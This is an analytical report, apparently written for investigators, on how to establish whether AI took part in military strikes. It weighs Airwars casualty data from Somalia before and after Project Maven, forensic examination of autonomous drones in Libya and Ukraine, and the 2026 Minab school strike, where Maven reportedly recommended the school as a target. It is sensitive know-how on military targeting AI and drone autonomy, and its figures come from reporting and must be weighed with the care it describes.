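Casualty data at least come from someone other than the attacking force, although recorders also use the force's statements. For Somalia, Airwars combines Somali and American news reports, military statements, Amnesty International's research, Somali posts on Twitter and replies to its own freedom-of-information requests, according to *Appendix A* (2023), part of a study of American strikes hosted by the law school at the University of California, Los Angeles. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had acknowledged 245 of the 329 likely American air strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda in the data at that time.

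Anyone recording strikes first has to decide which reports describe the same event, so that one strike isn't counted twice. The date, place and target are usually enough to tell. On 12 December 2017, for example, AFRICOM announced that it had destroyed a car bomb 65 kilometres southwest of Mogadishu, and a deputy governor said it was in the village of Mubarak. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia*, a strike-by-strike list, combined the two reports in one entry. When people have posted photographs or video, recorders can also match the buildings and roads shown with satellite images.

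The recorder then lists the victims as a range, notes who probably carried out the strike and grades the evidence. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* covered 99 alleged incidents of civilian harm from 2007 to late 2025:

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | The attacker accepts responsibility, or at least two credible sources report the harm and the attacker was probably active nearby | 37 | 91–167 |
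| Weak | Only one source | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Competing claims about who was responsible | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, or someone else was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |

The US military acknowledged five deaths over the whole period. Counting only the cases in the first grade gives at least 91 deaths, and adding the weak cases gives at least 180, so any comparison over time has to use the same grades throughout.

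Grades can also change. AFRICOM denied for a year that a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018 had killed civilians, then admitted it. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* now lists the case as confirmed. The grades do not cover how the military found the target.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) tries to overcome this problem by comparing all alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with all those in the two years after. It includes every alleged strike because the number that used Maven is classified. Airwars and The Intercept published the study together on 18 November 2026. For the arrival date, it relies on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by American special forces, in December 2017. Maven's developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage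 from the country.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars documented 64 strikes before Maven and 153 afterward. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. About one strike in seven reportedly killed or injured civilians before Maven, compared with more than one in five afterward. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduces harm or makes targeting more accurate. He acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of strikes.

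Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 in the first period to 0.52 in the second. At the earlier rate, the 153 strikes in the second period would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the extra strikes and 19 to the higher toll per strike. Strikes would be expected to increase if Maven worked as intended, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle, but also if the government had simply decided to bomb more.

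The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to slightly more than one in five (about 32 of 153), but this rise could be due to chance. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 20% to 25% of the time. A researcher would need roughly 500 strikes in each period to detect such a change reliably.

### The rules changed first

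A bigger problem, which Shabibi himself points out, is that other changes coincided with Maven's arrival. Shortly beforehand, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more extensively. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike, even without the software. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from Maven's, a problem statisticians call confounding.

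Some of the timing supports the rules as the explanation. Airwars lists seven members of one family reportedly killed in American air strikes on 16 August 2017, and two men killed by a drone strike on 16 October. On 12 November a strike killed three men who had gone to irrigate farmland. Amnesty International said the broader mandate had created the conditions for that attack, according to The Intercept (2019). AFRICOM disputed a description of its targeting standards but would not say what the standards were.

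These incidents killed 12 people in the last four months before Maven. If Airwars counted all 12, they make up nearly half of the 25 deaths in the two-year "before" period. Civilian harm seems to have been increasing before the software arrived.

The rules changed again when Trump returned to office in 2025 and lifted restrictions on strikes outside declared war zones. The United States carried out 124 air strikes in Somalia that year, more than under Presidents Biden, Obama and George W. Bush combined, according to figures from the research group New America cited in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). The military had Maven throughout Biden's presidency, so if access to the software drove the number of strikes, there should have been more of them in those years.

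Bad detections by Maven could still have contributed to the higher toll. Manson reports that the accuracy of its first models in unfamiliar terrain was at times below 10%, although Bot Mutiny notes that this figure may not apply to Somalia. The data are also compatible with Maven having reduced deaths per strike. If looser rules had raised deaths per strike by 65% and Maven had cut them by 20%, the net increase would be 32% (1.65 × 0.8 = 1.32), which matches Airwars' figures.

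### More attention, and then less

Recorders may also have found more of the deaths in the second period because more people were looking. Much of the information about strikes before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, not from Airwars itself. In March 2019 Amnesty International published *The Hidden US War in Somalia*, which drew on interviews with 142 survivors, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. The report attributed 14 deaths to five strikes, all in Lower Shabelle, the only region its researchers could investigate. Hours before it came out, The Nation reported, AFRICOM mentioned allegations of civilian casualties in a press release for the first time since the previous June.

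This extra attention benefited both periods, since Amnesty also investigated strikes from October and November 2017. Another strike it investigated, in Illimey, was on 6 December 2017. A researcher can't tell which period that strike belongs to without knowing which day in December Maven began work.

Errors can also come from attributing strikes to the wrong air force. The United Nations analyzed 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, according to a news article preserved by News Sniffer. It classed only 14 as American-supported and attributed 42 of the 57 civilian casualties to Kenyan forces. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes over a slightly longer period, probably using a broader definition. Even so, reattributing a few deadly incidents to another air force would considerably change the minimum count of 25 deaths.

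Studies of more recent years will have less official information to work with. According to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026), AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. It still announces strikes, and had acknowledged 106 in 2026 by 3 December. If documented deaths now fall, it may be because strikes have become safer or because the military has stopped publishing casualty estimates.

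### A better comparison

A researcher could separate Maven's effect from that of the rule changes by finding a second region where the same rules changed at the same time but Maven had not arrived. Suppose deaths per strike rose by 30% there and by 32% in Somalia. Something common to both places would then explain nearly all of the increase in Somalia. If deaths per strike had not changed in the second region, Maven would be a much more likely cause. Iraq and Syria cannot serve as the second region because Manson reports that Maven also arrived there in December 2017.

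Deployment dates for individual units would be even more useful. If one drone squadron received Maven's detections in January and another in September, a change caused by the software should appear at two different times, while a new presidential policy would affect both squadrons at once. Researchers could also plot strikes by month to see whether the increase began with the rules or with the software. A record of whether AI was used in each strike would be the most useful, but Central Command's answer about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi suggests that the military may not be able to produce one.

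Comparisons between whole wars face the same difficulty. Shoker and Dorsey cite nearly 1,700 civilian deaths that Airwars documented in the first 40 days of the Iran war, or about 42 a day, and a reported average of 300 a day during the 2003 "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq. But the invasion of Iraq included a ground war, and recorders in the two countries worked with different sources and levels of access, so the lower figure for Iran is not proof that AI saves lives.

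### From counts to claims

High strike totals are some evidence that a force used AI throughout a campaign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force using target-finding software has a 60% chance of hitting several hundred new targets a day for weeks, and a force not using it has a 30% chance. Observing that pace gives a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise a 50% belief that the force used the software to 67%. Strike totals are evidence that a force has the software only to the extent that they are evidence that the force used it.

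The pace of strikes and casualty figures can at most help an investigator make an initial estimate of how likely it is that software helped select a particular building. They cannot establish that it did. Once other evidence has identified the strike, investigators need casualty records to establish who died there.

A strike count could be most useful for testing a claim that human review is nominal, provided that an outsider also knows the size of the staff. With ten-hour shifts and 342 targets a day, a cell of 2,000 people, like the one that supported the invasion of Iraq, would have more than 58 person-hours per target. A team of 20, like the one that used Maven at Fort Bragg, would have 35 person-minutes. These are averages, and a commander could spend hours on one target and seconds on the next. But if a leaked staff roster showed that only three people had reviewed the day's list, the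 average review could have lasted no more than about five minutes, whatever the official procedure required.

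## Wreckage and captured drones

Investigators can take apart a drone that comes down without exploding. If it was an autonomous weapon, it carried the software that selected its target, and some of that software may have survived.

### Taking a drone apart

GIJN advises reporters to photograph every serial number, batch code and maker's logo, and to ask who made, sold, shipped and paid for each component and who authorised its export. Reporters can then use customs declarations and export licences to trace a chip to a distributor, and sometimes to the buyer. These records show how a part reached an army, but not what it did in flight.

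An examiner of a wrecked or captured drone identifies the processor, the cameras, the satellite navigation receiver and anything that could carry a radio signal, and works out how they connect. If the memory survived, she copies it. It may hold flight logs, altitude data, images and video, according to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025). The software is the most useful evidence and the hardest to get. An examiner who can read it can look for the kinds of object it recognises and for any step where it waits for a person's approval.

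Commercial drones are easier to examine because specialists often already have reference copies of their software. They lack such copies for military drones, which may also encrypt their memory or destroy themselves. In July 2026, Ukraine shot down a Russian Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone, that had a separate circuit to set off an explosion when somebody opened the top cover, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Examiners also need to analyse the controller, because a drone is only part of a system, according to JAPCC's *Drone Forensics*. In a war, the controller usually stays with the enemy.

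### Checking after use

Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mostly try to detect production, since making those weapons takes special materials and equipment. A simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that pick their own targets. In *Sherlock Drone*, a RUSI Journal article written with Marcel Plichta, Zachary Kallenborn therefore argues that inspectors should concentrate on whether a force is using, or has used, such a weapon in combat. Russia and Ukraine have fielded more than a million drones and lose them constantly, so inspectors would have plenty of lost drones to examine. Kallenborn accepts that checking after use would not stop every violation, but thinks the threat of sanctions could deter the worst ones.

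Under his rules of evidence, a chip designed for AI does not prove that a drone chose its own target, because the chip may only have helped it navigate or stay pointed at something a person had picked. The absence of such a chip, however, is strong evidence that the drone could not have chosen its own target. He also treats the lack of any means of receiving commands as strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously.

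Finding an AI chip in a drone is weaker evidence that it selects its own targets than finding no chip is that it doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI chip is present in 95% of drones that select their own targets and 30% of other drones. Finding a chip then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, which would raise the probability that the drone selects its own targets from 20% to 44%. Finding no chip has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.07, which would lower that probability from 20% to less than 2%.

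A missing AI chip is evidence that a weapon doesn't use machine learning, but a weapon can select targets without it. In August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced that Russia had begun fitting some Geran-2 drones, its version of the Iranian Shahed, with a seeker that finds radar stations by the signals they emit. The announcement (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *War&Sanctions*, 2026) doesn't mention AI in the seeker, and homing on a radar signal doesn't require it.

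If a drone had no receiver, nobody could have steered it after launch. But an investigator has to be sure that the receiver was never there, since a fire may have destroyed it. She must also show that the drone could pick out one object from others, because a drone that flies to coordinates chosen by a person doesn't need a receiver either. Finding a receiver doesn't rule out that the drone selected its own target, because the operator may not have used it.

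### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation that an autonomous weapon attacked people concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. In 2020 the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel added that operators had programmed these systems to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

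This wording does not establish that any particular attack was autonomous. The "or" means that ordinary piloted drones could have carried it out. "Without requiring" means that the weapon could work if it lost its link, but the link may still have been on when it struck. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 can fly under manual control as well as autonomously.

The panel's two paragraphs on the subject give no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack, and cite no flight log or examination of the software. A footnote to its account of the fighting lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media. An annex contains a one-page infographic on the weapon. The panel's mandate may explain why it went no further. Delivering a Kargu-2 to Libya broke the embargo no matter how anyone flew it, and the panel listed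 the transfer among Turkey's violations. That finding required the panel to establish possession, but not how the drone found its targets.

The same UN report also reproduces a Libyan technical committee's findings on a drone attack that killed about 30 people at a military academy in Tripoli in January 2020. The committee identified a laser-guided Chinese missile, the Blue Arrow 7, from the fragments. This type of missile flies to a spot marked by a laser, so the fragments are evidence that an operator had picked the target.

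The panel did not specify whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone, as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) called the episode only a "possible use". But an article from The Verge, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in its online casebook, reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" because of the drones. In the panel's text, those words refer to the Pantsir air defence systems named in the preceding sentence.

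Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industries agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, though he acknowledged that Turkish platforms could carry the technology. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously at all, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). But STM had described the Kargu as using machine learning to "select and engage targets", in the paraphrase given by The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy when selling it and to play it down when facing a UN report, so both statements are weak evidence of what the drone can do.

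A Kargu-2 recovered from the battlefield could help establish whether the drone selected its own target, if its log recorded which mode it was in and whether it was receiving commands when it dived. Without such a log, there is good evidence that the drone reached Libya but weak evidence that it selected a target there.

### One module, many weapons

Ukraine has published far more detail about Russian weapons. Its military intelligence agency keeps a public database of foreign parts found in them. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the database held 6,377 component records in mid-November 2026, nine of them for products of the American chipmaker Nvidia. Those products came from a range of attack drones, a cruise missile and Zala reconnaissance drones. Reconnaissance drones do not attack, so Russian engineers plainly have uses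 for these computers other than carrying out attacks.

The part usually found is the Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software on board. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence said it had found one in the V2U, a new attack drone in use around Sumy. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported that the agency described the drone's key feature as the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets".

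The V2U's published hardware doesn't show who or what chose its targets. The drone had a camera, a Jetson computer and only one satellite navigation module, which suggests that it navigated by comparing the view below with stored photographs. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that the same computer can also run AI models on the camera's pictures, but their performance depends on how well engineers trained them. The drone also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, and operators could use the mobile network to fly it by hand, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*.

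The explanation of how the V2U drone navigates was partly a guess. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* said the drone "presumably" compares camera images with stored ones. UNITED24 Media, working from the same agency's findings, stated this as fact.

Investigators have interpreted the same module very differently. After an Nvidia Jetson Orin was found in a Shahed drone, analysts quoted in UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* said it was for terminal targeting, or guidance in the last part of the flight. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported a Ukrainian general's claim that it made the drone a platform that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". The cautious reading has held up better. In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises the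 Ukrainian government on radio technology, said it was still "a question of time" before Shaheds used AI to identify targets, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

Ukrainian intelligence was more careful in its August announcement, which also covered a Jetson Orin in the new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile. It wrote only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI, which is about as much as anyone can conclude from a chip.

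### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old university student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) explained why Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage believe no pilot was involved. One outside expert called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of AI guidance killing civilians.

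Suspicion had started five days earlier, when Beskrestnov reported a Molniya that attacked with a camera and a computer but no control antenna, according to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026). According to the summary of the findings in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone that killed Bubynets was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside the drones.

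All of this would also fit a drone that navigates by camera to coordinates a person has chosen. The terrain images investigators recovered from the computer fit that explanation because they are evidence of navigation, which arms control advocates have not worried about much. Russia and Ukraine also use "last mile" guidance, in which a pilot marks the target. That is unlikely here because the pilot would need a link to see and mark the target, and investigators found no antenna.

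The software distinguishes these possibilities. Ukrainian officials said the memory was unencrypted, and that they could tell from the code which types of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. On this account, an operator sent the drone to a particular gas station, and on arrival it selected the object to hit. That meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, though people had chosen the gas station. The drone struck a wall before reaching its target, so nobody can be sure what it had selected, and Kramer writes only that propane tanks were most likely.

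So the conclusion depends mainly on code that Ukrainian officials described but the newspaper did not publish. The reporters could verify some of the rest. Officials showed them two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia, which had no reason to want it to be true, confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. But as Meduza noticed, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. This problem is common in the field because a drone that works destroys much of the evidence, so the best specimens come from drones that failed.

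Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module is the weaker part of the case, because many other Russian weapons contain one. If Ukraine let independent specialists copy the memory and publish the list of target types, the case would no longer depend on the word of a government at war with Russia.

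There is also reason to start by assuming that full autonomy is fairly unlikely. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that systems with AI functions typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. Both sides have since been testing drones that do. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that his country is testing them in Crimea, which makes the claim about Russia easier to believe.

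### A receiver that is easy to miss

Russian investigators take Ukrainian drones apart too. Volunteers from a group that trains Russian drone operators wrote a 100-page report on the Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks. They found a Qualcomm processor that can analyse images from several cameras, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). They also photographed antennas built into the wings.

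A Russian blogger reported that the Hornet pilot's signal blends in with ordinary Wi-Fi traffic, and others admitted that the army's drone detectors do not cover the frequencies it uses. A soldier whose detector stayed quiet, or an examiner who checked only the outside for an antenna and found none, might wrongly conclude that nobody was flying the drone. An analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says the drone can select a truck by itself when the link fails, but that the precise role of AI remains unclear. The manufacturer would not comment.

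### Signs in flight

Outsiders often have no wreck to examine, only video, radar tracks or witness accounts. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions faster than a human's and for large groups of drones that adapt together. A third sign is an attack that continues through jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. People could still be choosing the targets in each case.

| What observers see | Explanation without autonomous selection | Evidence that would help to decide |
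|---|---|---|
| A reaction too fast for a pilot | A pilot chose the target earlier, and software is only following it | Proof that the object came into view after the last contact with a pilot |
| Many drones moving together | Each follows a programmed route, or has its own pilot | The group changes its plan when something unexpected happens |
| An attack that continues under jamming | A fibre-optic cable, fixed coordinates, last-mile guidance or a frequency the jammer misses | Fibre, stored coordinates, antennas or target-recognition code in a wreck |

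Reaction speed is the hardest sign to use. People need roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and a video link adds a delay. So if a truck drove out of a barn and a drone swerved after it a tenth of a second later, the drone would be reacting without a pilot. But the observer would have to know when the truck came into the drone's view, and whether a pilot had marked it before it went into the barn.

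*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A pilot would be unlikely to do that deliberately, so the video is decent evidence that software was steering at the end, but not that software had chosen the vehicle.

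Coordination is persuasive evidence of AI use only when many drones are involved. Directing hundreds of drones individually would take a great many pilots, but six people could fly the six drones over Zaporizhzhia, so the size of that group proves very little. A data link found in a wreck may not help either. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update, July 25, 2025* (2025) reported that Ukrainian investigators had that month described a Russian drone with a radio module that could connect it to a ground station or to another drone. A link to a ground station keeps a person in contact with the drone, while a link to another drone could let the drones coordinate among themselves.

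Resistance to jamming is a weaker sign of autonomy than it used to be, because drones that trail a glass fibre back to the pilot have spread widely on the front. These drones emit no radio signal and cannot be jammed. Beskrestnov warned in July that Russia was testing a fibre-optic Molniya. An observer on the ground would detect no radio signal from either that drone or the autonomous one, but an investigator with access to the wreck could tell them apart by looking for the fibre.

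### Choices made before launch

All these methods examine software carried on the weapon, so they cannot detect decision-support systems in a headquarters. A reporter could trace parts of the Tomahawk that hit the girls' school in Minab to British manufacturers. But even an intact missile with every file readable would add only the coordinates, the route and perhaps when somebody loaded them, not how the building came to be on a target list.

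Local air defence officials in Zaporizhzhia say that Russia has been testing its autonomous drones on gas stations and military recruitment centres, but it is not clear why Russia chose them. A planner may have picked the gas station off a map, or a program may have suggested it. Here too, the investigators had the drone's computer, its pictures of the terrain and its code, but could not tell from them how the target was chosen.

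## One strike examined by every method: the school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Reporters, casualty recorders, UN investigators and members of Congress have tried to find out why. Within two weeks they had strong evidence of whose missiles hit the school, but nearly seven months passed before anyone published a specific account of what targeting software had done.

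### The missile and the building

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and reporters used old satellite images to date the separation. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence was built between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. By the time of the strike, the watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gives the same dates. It also reports that the attack hit a public clinic, which a wall had separated from the base since about 2024. This suggests that the planners' information about the base was out of date in more than one place.

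On 8 March Iran's Mehr News Agency released a video of a missile diving into the compound. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, found that the video was filmed from a construction site opposite the base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Bellingcat identified the missile as an American Tomahawk, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* noted. But the video shows the missile hitting the base, while smoke already seems to be rising from the school. To connect the same type of missile to the school, investigators also needed satellite images, which showed precision damage there from around the same time. They also needed to know that only the United States was firing Tomahawks in this war.

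Iranian state media also published photographs of Tomahawk parts on a table in front of the school. Alone, the photographs would be weak evidence, because Iran controlled the site, wanted to blame the United States and could have collected the parts from the base. President Trump blamed Iran in March, and in July he suggested without evidence that images of the fragments could be "AI generated".

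The US military had less reason to blame itself. Reuters (2026) first reported on 5 March, before the video appeared, that American investigators thought US forces were likely responsible. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

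The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the school was "the intended point of impact", rejecting the explanation that a missile aimed at the base had missed. Its investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, YAC News reported, and found that two munitions had hit the school a short time apart. After the first hit downstairs, children went up to the floor above, where the second munition hit them. AP, which had published its own reconstruction in the summer, could not verify how many munitions hit the school. If the mission is right, the missiles went where their operators sent them and the mistake was in the choice of target, which investigators cannot explain from weapon fragments.

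### Counting the dead

Iranian state media eventually reported 168 deaths, and Iran's football team wore that number on its jackets when it arrived at the World Cup. The prosecutor in Minab reported 156 deaths. Neither figure came with a public list of names. Iran had shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and victims' families feared punishment for speaking out.

Airwars spent months searching public sources for the victims' identities. It named 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The other 34 included 26 school staff and five parents who had each lost at least one child. Airwars puts the full death toll at between 157 and 168.

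The UN mission also gave 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both numbers match Airwars' exactly, so the mission may have used the same list. If so, there is only one careful count. The mission had no access to Iran. Its chair told the Human Rights Council that it interviewed 73 witnesses, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), but its report also covers Iran's killing of protesters, so many of the interviews were presumably not about Minab.

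### Officials blame people and old data

On 11 March four news organisations reported on the military inquiry. People briefed on its preliminary findings told The New York Times that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data, supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), that still labelled the school a military target. Reuters cited two sources, The Intercept two officials and Bowman and colleagues one. Readers can't tell whether these were five different people, or how many of them had also spoken to the Times. Even five separate sources would have been describing the same inquiry, so their agreement is good evidence of what the investigators had found but adds little evidence that they were right.

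Officials told the Times that investigators had looked at whether AI models, "data crunching programs" or other technical means were to blame. The officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that a common human mistake was more likely. But they stressed that the findings were preliminary, and that nobody yet knew why the old data had gone unchecked. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, took the Times's reporting to mean that planners had not necessarily used the part of Maven that runs on Claude.

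A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) put it more firmly in its headline. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, that analysts had overlooked public information about the school and changes in satellite images. The base was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and if anything had seemed odd, they could have asked for a software comparison of old and new images.

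Much of this describes how targeting normally works. The military experts Albergotti consulted did not know whether anyone had requested the image comparison for Minab. Albergotti nonetheless concluded that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong". The same article explained that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them.

Albergotti also argued that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than a human-led system. Simulated trials by the evaluator Vals AI, published in November, weaken that argument. Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target 69% to 72% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The trials are evidence that a capable model can make this kind of mistake, but not evidence of what Central Command's software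 did in February.

### A note from 2019 and warnings from 2026

In June reporters learned that an American intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. The analyst logged remarks in a digital tool, but the tool had no connection to the main database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times after 2019, but no one updated its entry.

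The Decoder credits this account to the Los Angeles Times. But it also says the DIA had not directly answered questions from Bloomberg, which had published a story on 26 June about an analyst's missed remark. The Los Angeles Times was probably carrying Bloomberg's article, so the two should count as one report. An unnamed US official told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago. This official could be a second source, or the same source talking to another reporter.

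The analyst's note never reached the planners, but other warnings apparently did. CNN reported in July that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites two sources who said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats CNN's account and adds no new source.

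Cohen also found that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which the DIA reviews all the satellite imagery and other intelligence about a strike. The DIA almost always does this review after a notable strike. The first two stages were complete within a week and indicated American responsibility. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but one of Cohen's sources responded that both could have gone ahead at once. Without the review, Congress and the courts have one fewer document to request.

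At this point an outsider could have explained the whole strike without mentioning software, by saying that the database had an old label, one analyst's correction was lost, and hurried commanders ignored the warnings.

### Maven's recommendation

On 18 September Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes the events it described. The old data still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System along with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes.

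Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, the officials said. They expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. Few others were in a position to catch the mistake. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of any such team in the Defense Department looked at the site until the missiles were in the air.

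Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These comments do not deny that Maven recommended the school. A person familiar with the work said that Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and point out inconsistencies. The additions suggest that Maven lacked such a check in February, which fits the officials' account. They are not strong confirmation, because a supplier might well add such a check after a disaster whatever the cause.

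Bloomberg's sources had worked on the review, so they were probably better informed than the former officials who spoke in March. They could also have had reasons to stress the software, because senior commanders look better if staff trusted a contractor's product than if the commanders ignored warnings. Torpey and EconoTimes both took the recommendation from Bloomberg, so the claim still depends on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

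The published accounts don't show how much the recommendation mattered. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If staff gave Maven 1,100 candidates and it recommended 1,000 of them, its selection made little difference. If it recommended 1,000 out of 10,000, its ranking could well have been the reason missiles hit Minab that morning. The accounts also don't show which part of Maven produced the recommendation. It could have been a language model, a statistical ranking or a simple rule that picked out Revolutionary Guard facilities.

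This example uses invented numbers to weigh the March and September reports together. Klare reported that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign. Suppose an outsider therefore began with an 80% belief that Maven had recommended this target, or odds of 4 to 1. Officials might blame human error 90% of the time if Maven had played no part, and might still do so 60% of the time if it had, because the old label was a human error in either case. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, which lowers the belief only to 73%. If Bloomberg's account is ten times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, the belief then rises to 96%. A reader who suspects the sources' motives and uses a ratio of 3 instead would end at 89%.

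### How both accounts can be true

The claim that humans were to blame is compatible with AI involvement, because it concerns who failed in a duty, not which steps software carried out. In Bloomberg's account, people let the record go out of date, software turned it into a recommendation, and people accepted the recommendation. An official could truthfully say in March that the error did not come from new technology, because the wrong label was older than the war. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* had described a similar combination of outdated data, a fast, software-supported process, and too little human review.

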